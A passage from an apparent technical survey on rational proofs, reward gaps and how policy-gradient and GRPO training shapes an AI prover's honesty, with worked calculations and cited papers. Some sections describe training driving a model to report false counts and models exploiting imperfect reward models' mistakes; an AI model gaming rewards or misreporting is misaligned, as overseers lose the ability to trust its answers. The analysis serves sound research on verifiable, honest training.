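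The definition of the reward gap changes accordingly. If the verifier reaches a wrong answer, at least one prover must have lost more than 1/g of his own payment in some part of the conversation, compared with what he would have earned if the provers had played that part properly. A loss in the total payment would not be enough, because the prover who caused it might not be the one whose payment falls.

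For a single NEXP question, the protocol is almost the same as before. Both provers receive 1/2 for "no". For "yes", both receive 1 if an ordinary proof succeeds and −1 if it fails. A false "no" earns each prover 1/2 instead of 1, so the guaranteed loss is 1/2. Payments range from −1 to 1, so the normalised gap is 1/4. The paper gives the guaranteed loss as 5/6, but this is the loss for a false "yes".

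The main difference appears when the machine asks g questions one after another. The first prover announces the final answer and an answer to each question. The verifier runs the machine with the answers to the questions and pays the first prover −1 if the result contradicts the announced final answer. Otherwise, the verifier picks one question at random, gets its answer from two other provers, and pays the first prover 1 if that answer matches his and 0 if it doesn't.

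The other two provers are paid only for the question they receive, so they do best by answering it correctly. The first prover earns the same for a correct "no" as for a correct "yes", so he gains nothing by changing which questions the machine asks. If he answers one question wrongly, he loses 1/g on average. The normalised gap for the whole protocol is at least 1/(4g). For 20 successive questions, this bound is 1/80, compared with about 1 in 6.3 million when cooperating provers answer every possible question in parallel.

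To prove that non-cooperative provers cannot do even better, Chen and colleagues again use a machine with an NEXP oracle to search the possible payments. The verifier's coin tosses can lead to exponentially many outcomes, too many for a polynomial-time machine to examine, so they merge outcomes with nearly equal payments. The number of remaining outcomes is proportional to g, and merging changes each prover's expected payment by less than 1/(4g), which is too little to make a wrong answer appear correct.

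| Normalised gap | Provers who share their pay | Provers who maximise their own pay |
|---|---|---|
| constant | a constant number of NEXP questions | the same problems |
| noticeable | polynomially many parallel NEXP questions | polynomially many successive NEXP questions |
| exponentially small | exponential time with parallel NP questions | the same problems |

With a constant gap, cooperative and non-cooperative provers can solve the same problems, because a machine can replace a constant number of successive questions with a larger constant number of parallel ones. With a noticeable gap, non-cooperative provers can solve at least as much as cooperative ones, and probably more.

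Non-cooperative provers with a noticeable gap can also solve everything in the bottom row, which covers what either kind of prover can solve with an exponentially small gap. This follows from the theorem of Chen and colleagues together with Malizia's list of classes that complexity theorists have proved equal, which includes polynomial time with successive NEXP questions and exponential time with parallel NP questions. The verifier can solve fewer problems only if it requires a constant gap, assuming that polynomially many successive questions solve more than a constant number do.

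This depends on the provers keeping their payments separate. Suppose a machine asks three questions in turn, and the right answer to each is "no". The first prover then earns 1 and the other two earn 1/2 each, for a total of 2. Now suppose he falsely answers "yes" to the first question, which leads the machine to ask two further questions whose right answer is "yes". If the verifier picks the first question, the other provers contradict him and the total is 1. If it picks either of the others, all three provers earn 1 and the total is 3. The average is 7/3, so provers who secretly pool their payments earn 1/3 more by lying. The verifier must therefore prevent them from sharing money as well as from talking during the protocol.

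## Turning payments into accept-or-reject verdicts by repetition

Several of the protocols so far turn an ordinary proof into a payment by paying the prover when the verifier accepts. Under a certain condition, a verifier can also turn a payment into an ordinary proof. The guarantee would then hold even against provers who don't care about money, and the verifier could strengthen it by repeating the proof. However, repeating a payment and averaging the results leaves the normalised reward gap unchanged.

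### From a payment to a coin toss

Suppose all payments are between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues replace a payment of R with a coin toss that pays 1 with probability R and 0 otherwise, which leaves the expected payment of every strategy unchanged. If the verifier treats a 1 as "accept" and a 0 as "reject", the probability of acceptance equals the expected payment. A lie that lowers the expected payment by 0.1 therefore lowers the chance of acceptance by ten percentage points.

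The verifier has only fair coins, so it must round the payment R. For a gap of 1/100, it tosses eight coins to draw a whole number from 1 to 256, and accepts if the number is at most 256R, rounded up. A payment of 0.79 becomes an acceptance probability of 203/256, or about 0.793. Rounding adds at most 1/256 to any probability, so more than half of the gap remains. Each additional coin halves the maximum rounding error.

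Economists use the same trick to get honest forecasts from people whose attitude to risk is unknown. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) describes a rule that pays a forecaster a fixed prize if his prediction error is smaller than an independently drawn random number, and a smaller prize otherwise. His forecast affects only his chance of winning the larger prize, so he does best to be honest whatever his attitude to risk. This would also stop a risk-averse prover from moving his reported count of satisfying assignments towards half the total, and the verifier wouldn't need to know how risk-averse he is. However, the payment is noisier. In the example with 5 satisfying assignments out of 8, an honest prover's payment has a standard deviation of 0.24 dollars under the Brier rule, and 0.85 dollars if a random draw decides between 0 and 2 dollars.

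### The same threshold for every input

In an ordinary proof, the verifier believes a "yes" if it accepts often enough, and "often enough" means the same for every input. Chen and colleagues therefore require a uniform margin. Call the expected payment of the provers' best strategy on an input the *best payment* for that input. For some g that is at most polynomial in the input length n, the condition is

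lowest best payment on any "yes" input > highest best payment on any "no" input + 1/g,

where all inputs have length n. The left side is then the completeness of an ordinary proof, and the highest best payment on a "no" input is its soundness. (Rounding may reduce the margin to 1/(2g).) The verifier ignores the answer that the provers announce and looks only at how often it accepts.

A reward gap compares an honest and a dishonest strategy on the same input, while the uniform margin compares the best strategies on different inputs, so a protocol can have a large gap and no margin. In the conversion that pays 1/2 for "no" and, for "yes", pays 1 if an ordinary proof succeeds, honest provers earn 1 on "yes" inputs and 1/2 on "no" inputs, so the margin is 1/2. If the verifier instead pays 1/2 for "yes" and asks for a proof of "no", the gap is still 1/6, but honest provers earn more on "no" inputs,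 so the margin condition fails. Ordinary proofs with several provers probably cannot solve all the reversed NEXP problems that Chen and colleagues solve with a constant gap, so the condition probably fails for some of those problems too.

In that example, the verifier could still use the proofs of "no". Sometimes neither answer has a proof of this kind. Take the question of whether the largest group of mutual friends has exactly 50 people. The verifier asks whether there is a group of 50 and whether there is one of 51, and pays the average for the two answers. An honest prover earns

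- 1/2 if the largest group has fewer than 50 people,
- 3/4 if it has exactly 50,
- 1 if it has more than 50.

The "yes" inputs lie between two kinds of "no" inputs. Accepting only when the average payment is close to 3/4 wouldn't help, because a prover can always choose to earn less. If the largest group has 60 people, the prover can prove that there is a group of 50, falsely deny that there is one of 51, and earn exactly 3/4.

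### Why the majority question fails

The protocol for the majority question, which asks whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula, has the same problem. Under the Brier rule, an honest prover expects 2q² − 2q + 2 dollars when a fraction q of the assignments satisfy the formula. This is 1.58 dollars both for q = 0.3, where the answer is "no", and for q = 0.7, where it is "yes". After the coin toss, the verifier accepts with probability 0.79 in both cases, so repeating the protocol cannot distinguish them. The margin is negative, because the best expected payment is 2 dollars when no assignment satisfies the formula and 1.50 dollars when exactly half do.

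Accepting only if the prover also claims that the answer is "yes" does not solve the problem. The verifier then always rejects an honest prover with q = 0.3, but a dishonest one can report that exactly half of the assignments satisfy the formula, which earns 1.50 dollars whatever the truth is. An honest prover earns the same amount when exactly half do. The verifier accepts both with probability 0.75, so the margin is zero.

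If "yes" meant strictly more than half, the margin would be positive but only 2/4ⁿ of the budget. At n = 20, the verifier would need more than 10²⁴ runs to detect this margin reliably, while it could test all of the roughly one million assignments itself.

A better payment rule is unlikely to solve this problem with a single message. If a one-message rule had a uniform margin, the verifier could repeat its own coin tosses for the same message, which would turn the rule into an ordinary one-message proof. Azar and Micali point out that if such proofs could answer every majority question, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to finitely many levels, which complexity theorists consider unlikely. Majority questions do have ordinary proofs with many rounds, but those don't come from converting the Brier payment.

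### How many runs a verdict takes

When there is a margin, the verifier repeats the proof and counts how often it accepts. For completeness c and a margin of 1/g between completeness and soundness, Chen and colleagues use

96 (log n) g² / c

runs, where the logarithm is natural. The verifier accepts overall if more than a fraction c(1 − 1/(4g)) of the runs end in acceptance. The probability of a wrong verdict is then at most 1/n, for both true and false claims.

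For g = 100, n = 1,000 and c = 0.9, this is 96 × 6.91 × 10,000 / 0.9, or about 7.4 million runs. The verifier needs about 6.6 million acceptances to believe the claim. If the original payments have a margin of 1/100 and rounding reduces it to 1/200, the formula gives four times as many runs, or about 29 million. Tossing a few more coins for each payment avoids most of this increase.

The square arises because the typical gap between the observed and true acceptance rates shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. If the true rate is 0.9, the standard deviation of the observed rate is 0.03 after 100 runs, three times the margin of 0.01. After 10,000 runs it is 0.003, small enough to detect the margin. A margin ten times smaller would take a hundred times as many runs. The logarithm comes from the permitted error probability of 1/n and has much less effect. Reducing that probability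 from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of runs.

The factor of 96 is much larger than necessary. By Hoeffding's inequality, 2(log n)g² runs are enough if the verifier sets its threshold halfway between completeness and soundness. In the example, that is about 138,000 runs instead of 7.4 million. This bound also removes the division by c, but it still grows with g².

The verifier can then go back to paying the provers, using the overall verdict and the same fee of 1/2 for "no". With an error of at most 1/1,000, every wrong answer costs the provers at least 0.499 of the budget. A budget of about 2 dollars is therefore enough to make a lie cost 1 dollar, but the verifier must run the original protocol 138,000 times. Doing these runs one after another multiplies the number of rounds by the same factor. Chen and colleagues point to more efficient methods that repeat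 proofs in parallel.

This works only for a noticeable margin. If the margin is exponentially small, the number of runs is exponentially large.

### Paying a quantum server

A quantum computer can solve some problems that probably take an ordinary computer far too long. The yes-or-no problems it can solve in polynomial time form the class BQP. Suppose the verifier is an ordinary computer that buys answers to such problems from a quantum server. The honest server must be able to do its part of the proof in quantum polynomial time, which rules out the known ordinary proofs for PSPACE.

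*Sumcheck-based delegation of quantum computing to rational server* adapts the protocol for adding up a list of numbers. The probability that a quantum circuit outputs 1 is a sum over exponentially many paths through the circuit, and an ordinary computer can quickly calculate any one path's contribution, which may be a complex number. The server states the probability. The verifier picks a random path, tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 plus half the real part of the path's contribution, and pays by the Brier rule. This works for any set of basic operations that each act on only a few quantum bits, while Morimae and Nishimura had to tailor their payment rules to particular sets.

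The average contribution of a path is tiny, so the coin is almost exactly fair for every circuit, and an honest server earns almost exactly three quarters of the Brier budget whatever the answer is. For a circuit with 10 quantum bits and 20 operations, a server that reports a probability of 1/3 instead of 2/3 loses about 2 × 10⁻²³⁶ of the budget. The payment has a negligible gap and no noticeable margin, so repetition doesn't help, just as it doesn't for the majority question.

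#### Raising the gap to a constant

The same paper shows how to raise the gap of what it calls a constrained protocol. In such a protocol, an honest "yes" on any "yes" input must earn noticeably more than a false "yes" can earn on any "no" input. The verifier must also be able to calculate both the largest possible payment and a polynomial bound on the margin in polynomial time.

This condition is less demanding than that of Chen and colleagues because it doesn't limit what a server can earn by truthfully saying "no". The verifier needs no such limit because it rejects every "no". If the server says "yes", the verifier accepts with probability equal to the payment divided by the largest possible payment. This gives an ordinary proof, which the verifier repeats until completeness and soundness are far apart. Finally, the verifier pays for a proof of whichever answer the server announces, as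 with PSPACE problems. A quantum computer can answer a reversed question just as easily, so if every BQP problem has a constrained protocol, the server can prove a "no" in the same way as a "yes".

The method can work even if the original reward gap is exponentially small. Suppose the verifier starts with an ordinary proof with completeness 2/3 and soundness 1/3. It pays 1 for a "yes" if the proof succeeds, and a flat 2/3 − 1/2ⁿ for a "no". If the verifier accepts some true claim with probability exactly 2/3, a server that falsely says "no" loses only 1/2ⁿ, so the reward gap is negligible. But an honest "yes" earns at least 2/3 on average and a false "yes" at most 1/3, which leaves a margin of at least 1/3. About 125 repetitions reduce both kinds of error to at most one in a thousand, and paying for a proof of either answer then gives a gap of at least 0.998.

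Repetition does not enlarge the tiny gap in this example. The gap was small because the fee for "no" was badly chosen, and the final payment rule doesn't use that fee. The protocol for counting satisfying assignments can't be fixed this way, because honest and dishonest claims of "yes" can earn the same payment.

#### Whether such a protocol exists

Nobody has found a constrained protocol that works for every problem in BQP without unproved assumptions. Finding one would settle whether an ordinary computer can check the answers of a single quantum server without such assumptions. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation Beyond the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2026) lists this question as open.

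A constrained protocol with a constant number of rounds is unlikely, because it would place BQP in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The 2026 paper gives some hope for protocols with more rounds. It shows that, when both parties can query an oracle, an ordinary computer can check some quantum computations outside every level of the hierarchy.

If the server sends only one message, even a noticeable reward gap is probably impossible, with or without a uniform margin. Morimae and Nishimura prove this for messages of any polynomial length, provided that payments are at most polynomially large. With a noticeable gap, the right answer is "yes" exactly when some message leading to "yes" earns noticeably more than every message leading to "no". Since the verifier can compare any two messages by sampling their payments, the problem is in the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, which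 complexity theorists do not expect to contain all of BQP. This limit does not apply to the method for raising the gap, because the final protocol has more than one round.

The verifier can get a constant gap from a single server if we assume that the *learning with errors* problem is hard even for quantum computers, as cryptographers widely believe. The problem is to recover hidden numbers from linear equations that contain small random errors. On this assumption, Urmila Mahadev showed in 2018 how an ordinary computer can check any BQP computation in a constant number of rounds. A verifier that pays for acceptance in her protocol has a constant reward gap. As with rational arguments, the guarantee covers only servers with limited computing power, since a server that could solve the problem might get a false answer accepted.

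Newer protocols of this type also need fewer resources. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation with Quasilinear Resources, from Compiled Nonlocal Games* (Holler and Natarajan, 2026) describes one whose total resource use grows almost in proportion to the number of operations in the circuit, with an extra factor that is polynomial in the security parameter and in the logarithm of that number.

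## A prover trained by policy gradient: the gap against the noise

In all the protocols so far, the prover knows the payment rule and picks the strategy that earns the most on average. Training a model with rewards instead involves sampling its answers, recording the payment for each, and making the better-paid ones more likely, without ever computing an average payment. The reward gap can therefore influence the model only if it stands out from the random variation in the payments.

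### How policy gradient works

Researchers call this training method *policy gradient*, because "policy" is their word for a model's rule for choosing outputs. The simplest prover it could train has two possible answers. It gives the right answer with probability h and otherwise tells one fixed lie, such as adding one to the true count. The model has a single adjustable number θ, the logarithm of its odds of honesty, so

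h = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

At θ = 0 the model is honest half the time, and raising θ by 1 multiplies the odds of honesty by about 2.7.

At each training step the model gives an answer and the verifier computes a payment R. The trainer then changes θ in the direction that makes this answer more likely. The size of the change is R, times the slope of the logarithm of the answer's probability, times a small number η that the trainer chooses, the *learning rate*. The slope is 1 − h for the right answer and −h for the lie. The trainer therefore

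- adds η(1 − h)R to θ after an honest answer,
- subtracts ηhR from θ after a lie.

Suppose an honest answer earns r on average and the lie earns r − g, where g is the gap. The average change in θ, divided by η, is then

h(1 − h)r − (1 − h)h(r − g) = h(1 − h)g.

This push towards honesty is at most a quarter of the gap, which it reaches when the model is honest half the time. If the model is honest one time in a hundred, the push is about a hundredth of the gap, because the model rarely gives an honest answer that can be rewarded.

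A single step often makes the prover less honest, because rational proofs usually pay something for false answers too. A lie that earns 1.50 dollars becomes more likely next time, so honesty gains only on average. Trainers reduce this problem by subtracting a *baseline*, such as the average payment, from every payment. This leaves the average push unchanged, because a constant cancels as r does above. The payments still vary randomly, and if their standard deviation is σ, the push from one step has a standard deviation of about σ√(h(1 − h)).

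### Learning to count 1,000 bits

The next example is an original calculation, not a published result. In a list of 1,000 bits, 300 are 1. The model reports the number of 1s as either 300 or 301. The verifier then reads one random bit and pays the model between 0 and 2 dollars by the Brier rule.

| Report | Payment if the bit is 1 | Payment if the bit is 0 | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (true) | 1.020000 | 1.820000 | 1.580000 |
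| 301 | 1.022798 | 1.818798 | 1.579998 |

The reward gap between honest and dishonest provers is 0.000002 dollars. The payment for an honest report has a standard deviation of about 0.37 dollars, more than 180,000 times as large. If the model is honest half the time, one policy gradient step with a baseline pushes θ towards honesty by 0.0000005 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.18.

Suppose the trainer collects N payments for each report and compares the two averages. The difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.52/√N dollars, which equals the gap when N is about 7 × 10¹⁰. Even with that many payments per report, the false report has the higher average about one time in six.

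Most of this noise comes from reading different bits for the two reports, so the trainer can avoid it by using the same bit for both. The honest report then earns 0.0028 dollars less than the false one if the bit is 1, and 0.0012 dollars more if it is 0. The standard deviation of this difference is 0.0018 dollars, so about 840,000 comparisons bring the standard error down to the size of the gap. A policy gradient trainer can do this by sampling two answers, scoring both with the same verifier coins, and using each payment as the baseline for the other. This leaves the average gradient at h(1 − h)g.

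Larger lies are much easier to train away.

| Error in the count | Gap in dollars | Runs of each answer, separate coins | Runs of each answer, same coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000002 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 840,000 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 6 million | 8,400 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 420 | 84 |

Training would therefore soon make the model roughly right, while small errors could survive for a very long time.

The runs can use different lists, since a habit of adding one affects the payment on any list. But 840,000 comparisons take as much reading as 840 full lists, and a trainer who read those lists would know the true count for each. Paying for random bits is therefore a poor way to teach a model to count short lists. Counting directly isn't an option for a formula with 100 variables, which has too many assignments to check one by one.

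### The gap-to-noise ratio

The *gap-to-noise ratio*, r, is the reward gap divided by the standard deviation of the reward differences the model learns from. The standard error falls to the size of the gap after 1/r² runs. The same calculation gives the following figures for some of the earlier protocols.

| Protocol and lie | Normalised gap | Gap-to-noise ratio | Runs of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
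| Flat fee of 1/2 for "no", false "yes" | 1/6 | 0.35 | 8 |
| Partial totals, 1,024 numbers | 1/512 | 0.044 | 511 |
| Brier payment, 1,000 bits, same coins | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0011 | 840,000 |
| Brier payment, 1,000 bits, separate coins | 10⁻⁶ | 0.000004 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Counting satisfying assignments, 20 variables, same coins | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.000001 | 10¹² |

(The last row assumes that 5/8 of the assignments satisfy the formula.)

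In most of these cases, the number of runs is close to one over the normalised gap. With separate coins, the Brier payment needs closer to one over the square of the gap. Partial totals and the flat fee don't need shared coins, because the honest answer always earns the same amount and all the noise comes from the lie.

A negligible gap is therefore no more useful to a trainer than to a verifier who pays real money. With 100 variables, the number of runs in the last row would rise to about 10⁶⁰.

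### What a larger budget changes

A verifier who pays a person can make a lie cost more by multiplying all payments by a thousand. For a model trained by plain policy gradient, multiplying all rewards by a thousand has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by a thousand. The average gradient and its noise grow by the same factor, so the gap-to-noise ratio stays the same, as does the number of runs needed to distinguish the gap from the noise.

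The budget does matter if the trainer also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, as many trainers do to preserve its other abilities. The usual penalty is a constant b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose the model starts out honest with probability h₀. Leaving out a constant, the trainer then wants to maximise

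hg − b[h ln(h/h₀) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − h₀))].

At the best h, the slope of this expression is zero, which gives

g = b[ln(h/(1 − h)) − ln(h₀/(1 − h₀))].

The ideal result of training therefore multiplies the odds of honesty by exp(g/b).

The same holds with many possible answers. The ideal model's probability for each answer is the starting probability times exp(payment/b), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. The trainer's objective equals a constant minus b times the divergence from this ideal model, so every other model does worse. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had derived this formula by 2007, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it independently.

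With b = 0.04 and the gap of 0.000002 from the list of bits, the odds of honesty grow by a factor of only 1.00005. A model that starts with a 50% chance of being honest ends at 50.001%. Reaching 99% would take a gap of about 0.18, which would require a budget of 184,000 for the list of bits, 94 for partial totals, and 1.10 for a protocol with a gap of 1/6.

These budgets are numbers given to a model in training. Multiplying every payment by a thousand has the same effect on the ideal result as dividing b by a thousand, and neither change requires real money. But a weaker penalty also does less to stop training from changing the rest of the model's behaviour. A larger budget doesn't speed up learning either. It moves the point at which training should end, but the trainer still has to detect a gap that is the same size relative to the noise.

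### Dividing rewards by their spread

Many trainers rescale rewards automatically, which removes the effect of the budget. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training language models to reason, samples a group of answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that multiplying all rewards by a constant then changes nothing. (Some versions add a tiny number to the standard deviation before dividing, so the scale can still matter when the rewards in a group are almost equal.)

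Dividing by the spread would be an advantage if the verifier could calculate expected payments exactly, because even a small gap would be enough. Vojnovic and Yun show that, with two possible answers and very large groups, the better answer ends up with probability at least 1/(1 + b²), however small its lead. This is 99.8% for b = 0.04. But the payments in a rational proof are random, so dividing by the spread can reward the wrong answer.

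The list of 1,000 bits shows why. A model that reports 301 instead of 300 gains 0.0028 dollars if the bit is 1, which happens 30% of the time, and loses 0.0012 dollars if it is 0, which happens 70% of the time. The larger gain almost exactly makes up for its lower probability, which is why the true count is the best report. Suppose the verifier scores a group of answers on the same bit. The payments in the group are more spread out when the bit is 1 than when it is 0, in the same ratio of 28 to 12. Dividing by the spread therefore makes the gain and the loss equal in size, so a 30% chance of the gain no longer makes up for a 70% chance of the loss. Training then favours ever lower counts, down to 0. If more than half the bits were 1, it would favour higher counts, up to 1,000.

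Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this bias in models that predict the probability of random outcomes and traced it to the division. Without the division, the average push is proportional to the correct one. Their analysis focuses on a logarithmic payment rule, but they report the same pattern for the Brier rule.

In groups of two, only the order of the rewards matters, because the better answer always scores 1 and the worse one −1. Here the bias appears even with separate coins. Suppose the model chooses between the true count of 300 and the false count of 299, and is honest half the time at first. The false count gets the higher reward in 70% of the comparisons, whether or not the verifier reads the same bit for both. If b is 0.04, which was the default in a widely used software library, Vojnovic and Yun's formula implies that the model ends up lying 95% of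 the time. This holds for any budget, even though the payment rule makes honesty optimal.

With separate coins and very large groups, the spread is about 0.37 dollars in every group, so dividing by it is harmless, although it still cancels the effect of the budget. The result depends on the gap divided by both the spread and b, and for the list of bits, the model's honesty rises only from 50% to 50.003%.

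For a rational proof, it therefore seems best to share the coins and subtract the group's average, without dividing by the group's spread. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) recommends another option for a similar problem in recommender systems, which is to divide by the spread of a whole batch of questions. The paper observes that when differences within a group are as small as the noise, dividing by the group's own spread produces full-sized updates whose direction depends on chance. In a group of eight where one answer earns slightly more than seven equal ones, that answer gets a score of 2.47 however small its lead. Dividing by the batch's spread keeps such updates small.

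Larger groups do not always reduce the distortion. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines a reward that includes a bonus for diverse answers. Dividing by the spread shifted the point where training settles by up to 0.19, and the shift did not shrink steadily as groups grew. Models with 9 billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the predicted values for groups of four and eight.

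#### Groups in which every answer earns the same

Partial totals avoid this bias because an honest prover always passes, so its reward is never lower than a dishonest prover's. However, most groups have no effect on training because all their answers receive the same reward. If a model lies half the time and the verifier catches one lie in 512, all eight answers in a group receive the full reward 99.2% of the time.

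Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, analyse such silent groups for rewards of 0 or 1. When a group contains both rewards, GRPO's update is the difference between the average directions for the successful and failed answers, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. The variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its update multiplies the same difference by the standard deviation squared. DAPO, another variant, discards the silent groups and samples more. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight are silent on a large set of mathematics problems. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) likewise finds that questions a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong contribute little to training.

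For the partial totals, Bay and Yearick's formula gives an estimate of about 1,300 answers per group to reach 90% of the average update from an unlimited group. They note that the formula underestimates the number needed in extreme cases like this one. An easier solution is for the trainer to check every branch of the conversation instead of a random one, if reading the whole list is feasible.

### How large the training steps can be

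With small enough steps, the noise averages out and the gap determines the result. Researchers have worked out how small the steps need to be for the *bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions, receives a random reward each time, and has to find the best action. The learner's *regret* is how much less total reward it gets, on average, than if it always chose the best action. For the two-answer prover, regret is the gap times the expected number of lies.

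In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied policy gradient with a constant learning rate η and rewards between −1 and 1. With two actions, they found a sharp threshold for η close to the reward gap g. If η is slightly below g, the regret after T steps grows only with the logarithm of T. If η is above g, the regret on some problems grows roughly like T^(1 − g/η) or faster, which is the square root of T when η = 2g and T^0.8 when η = 5g.

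Their proof follows the odds of choosing the worse action, which for the prover are the odds of lying. In one step, these odds change on average by at most

−2η(1 − h)²(g − ηC),

where C is close to 1 when the learning rate is small. (Baudry and colleagues give each answer its own parameter, so a step with the same η changes the log-odds by twice as much as in the derivation above.) The gap lowers the odds of lying, while noise tends to raise their average. If chance doubles the odds half the time and halves them the other half, for example, the average rises by a quarter. The effect of the noise grows with the square of the learning rate and the effect of the gap only in proportion to it, so the gap dominates when the steps are small enough.

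With larger steps, an unlucky series of payments can make the model lie almost every time. The push h(1 − h)g then nearly disappears, and the model can remain dishonest for a very long time. Baudry and colleagues tested this with a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 training runs for each learning rate. They counted a run as a failure if it did worse than choosing between the two actions at random.

| Learning rate | Failed runs after 5,000 steps | Failed runs after 20,000 steps |
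|---|---|---|
| half the gap | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| the gap | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| twice the gap | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| five times the gap | 19.9% | 15.5% |

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that policy gradient eventually finds the best action with any constant learning rate. The failures in the table are consistent with this result, because convergence can take far longer than anyone is willing to train.

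Less noisy payments allow larger steps. If the average squared reward (and every higher moment) is at most s², Baudry and colleagues' condition becomes roughly η < g/s². *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) derives a similar threshold from the gaps and volatilities in a continuous-time model. For the list of 1,000 bits, with the average payment as the baseline, the limit on η is about 0.000015. For pairs of answers that share their coins, the same argument gives a limit of about 1.2, 80,000 times higher. With η at half of each limit, and ignoring random fluctuations, the model would need about 4 × 10¹¹ single answers, or about 6 million pairs, to go from 50% to 90% honesty.

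To choose a safe learning rate in advance, the trainer has to know a lower bound on the gap, which the reward guarantee of a rational proof provides. A trainer who doesn't know the gap can set the learning rate to √(log T/T). Baudry and colleagues show that the regret with two actions is then at most about √(T log T).

#### More than two possible answers

A prover that counts 1,000 bits has 1,001 possible answers, and with that many, a safe learning rate may be far smaller than the gap. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) constructs a problem with one best action, one that is almost as good, and a number of much worse ones. Early in training, the bad actions lose probability to the two good ones. Which of the two gains more depends on the noise, and by the time the bad actions are gone, that one has nearly all the probability. Lattimore proves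 that avoiding this can require a learning rate on the order of the gap squared.

Brier payments for a count resemble this construction. Reports of 299 and 301 earn almost as much as the true count of 300, while a report of 1,000 loses 0.98 dollars. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), Lattimore proves that a learning rate of

(smallest gap)² / (120 × largest gap × log(steps × actions))

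is safe when rewards are between 0 and 1. For the 1,000 bits and a trillion steps, this is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Larger steps may also work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Lattimore calls it "disappointing". But his construction shows that a small gap becomes a worse problem when some wrong answers are much more expensive than others.

Baudry and colleagues prove that if all wrong answers lose the same amount of reward, a learning rate slightly below 2g/(K + 2) is enough for K actions. This seems to be another reason, besides their larger gap, to favour partial totals over the Brier rule. With partial totals, a prover who hides an error in the best way loses 1/512 of the budget whether his total is wrong by one or by a thousand. However, none of these theorems covers a whole conversation.

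The bandit thresholds don't transfer directly to language models, which share their parameters across many questions. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) studies how the direction and size of each step affect whether such models converge when a checker scores their answers. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proposes setting the learning rate by the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, and reports better results with this rule for a 4-billion-parameter model.

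### Why a small gap slows training even without noise

If the trainer knew every expected payment exactly, the push towards honesty would still be only h(1 − h)g. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general version of this for language models. For any question, the gradient is at most a constant times

(standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3),

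where the constant depends on the model and the length of its output. The standard deviation here measures how much rewards differ between the model's own answers, and has nothing to do with the verifier's coins. For the two-answer prover it is g√(h(1 − h)), so a small gap always makes it small. The coins create noise that hides the gap, while a small spread between answers means there is little to learn in the first place.

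Razin and his co-authors found many questions with almost no spread in three of the seven datasets of a language benchmark, although the models' answers to them were far from the best possible. Training with rewards did little to improve these answers. The standard optimiser, Adam, did not solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so questions with a small spread still contribute little relative to the others. If a model played the importer's inspector, deliveries on which a misleading report costs it 19 cents would dominate training. Deliveries at the threshold, where such a report costs it a fiftieth of a cent, would have little effect on training, although they determine the reward gap.

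A reward can therefore rank every answer correctly and still be a bad teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to improve a model by a given amount grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the reward variance. If the gap is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is a hundred times longer. (For the two-answer prover with a fixed learning rate, the actual time is a thousand times longer.)

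They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A large reward model represented the true preferences, and they trained with several imperfect imitations of it, as well as a version that ranked all answers exactly as the true reward did but separated them less. All the rewards were on the same scale, so differences in budget don't explain the results. The imitation with the largest variance, 0.63, ranked only 66% of pairs of the model's own answers correctly. The version with the perfect ranking had a variance of 0.11, and training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. Across the rewards they tested, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the training reward after one pass through the data.

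Accuracy still mattered in longer training. With the imitations, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, because the model had begun to exploit their mistakes. Rational proofs don't have this weakness as long as the payment rule is correct. Their weakness is that, like the accurate but flat reward, they rank the answers correctly but reward them almost equally.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues found that a higher learning rate, more random sampling and a bonus for varied outputs did not help enough, but a short phase of training on correct examples did. On some datasets, a model given examples for 1% of the questions reached 96% of the reward it achieved with examples for all of them. A trainer could prepare a prover in the same way, using questions small enough to answer without the prover's help.

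## Language models trained with scoring rules and with graders that make mistakes

The prover in the last section had two possible answers and one adjustable number. Researchers have since trained language models under rewards with the same weaknesses. In some experiments, the reward barely falls when a report is slightly wrong. In others, a grader sometimes accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones.

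### Paying a model for its stated confidence

A model that earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has no reason to admit doubt, since a lucky guess pays as well as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier rule to this reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right,
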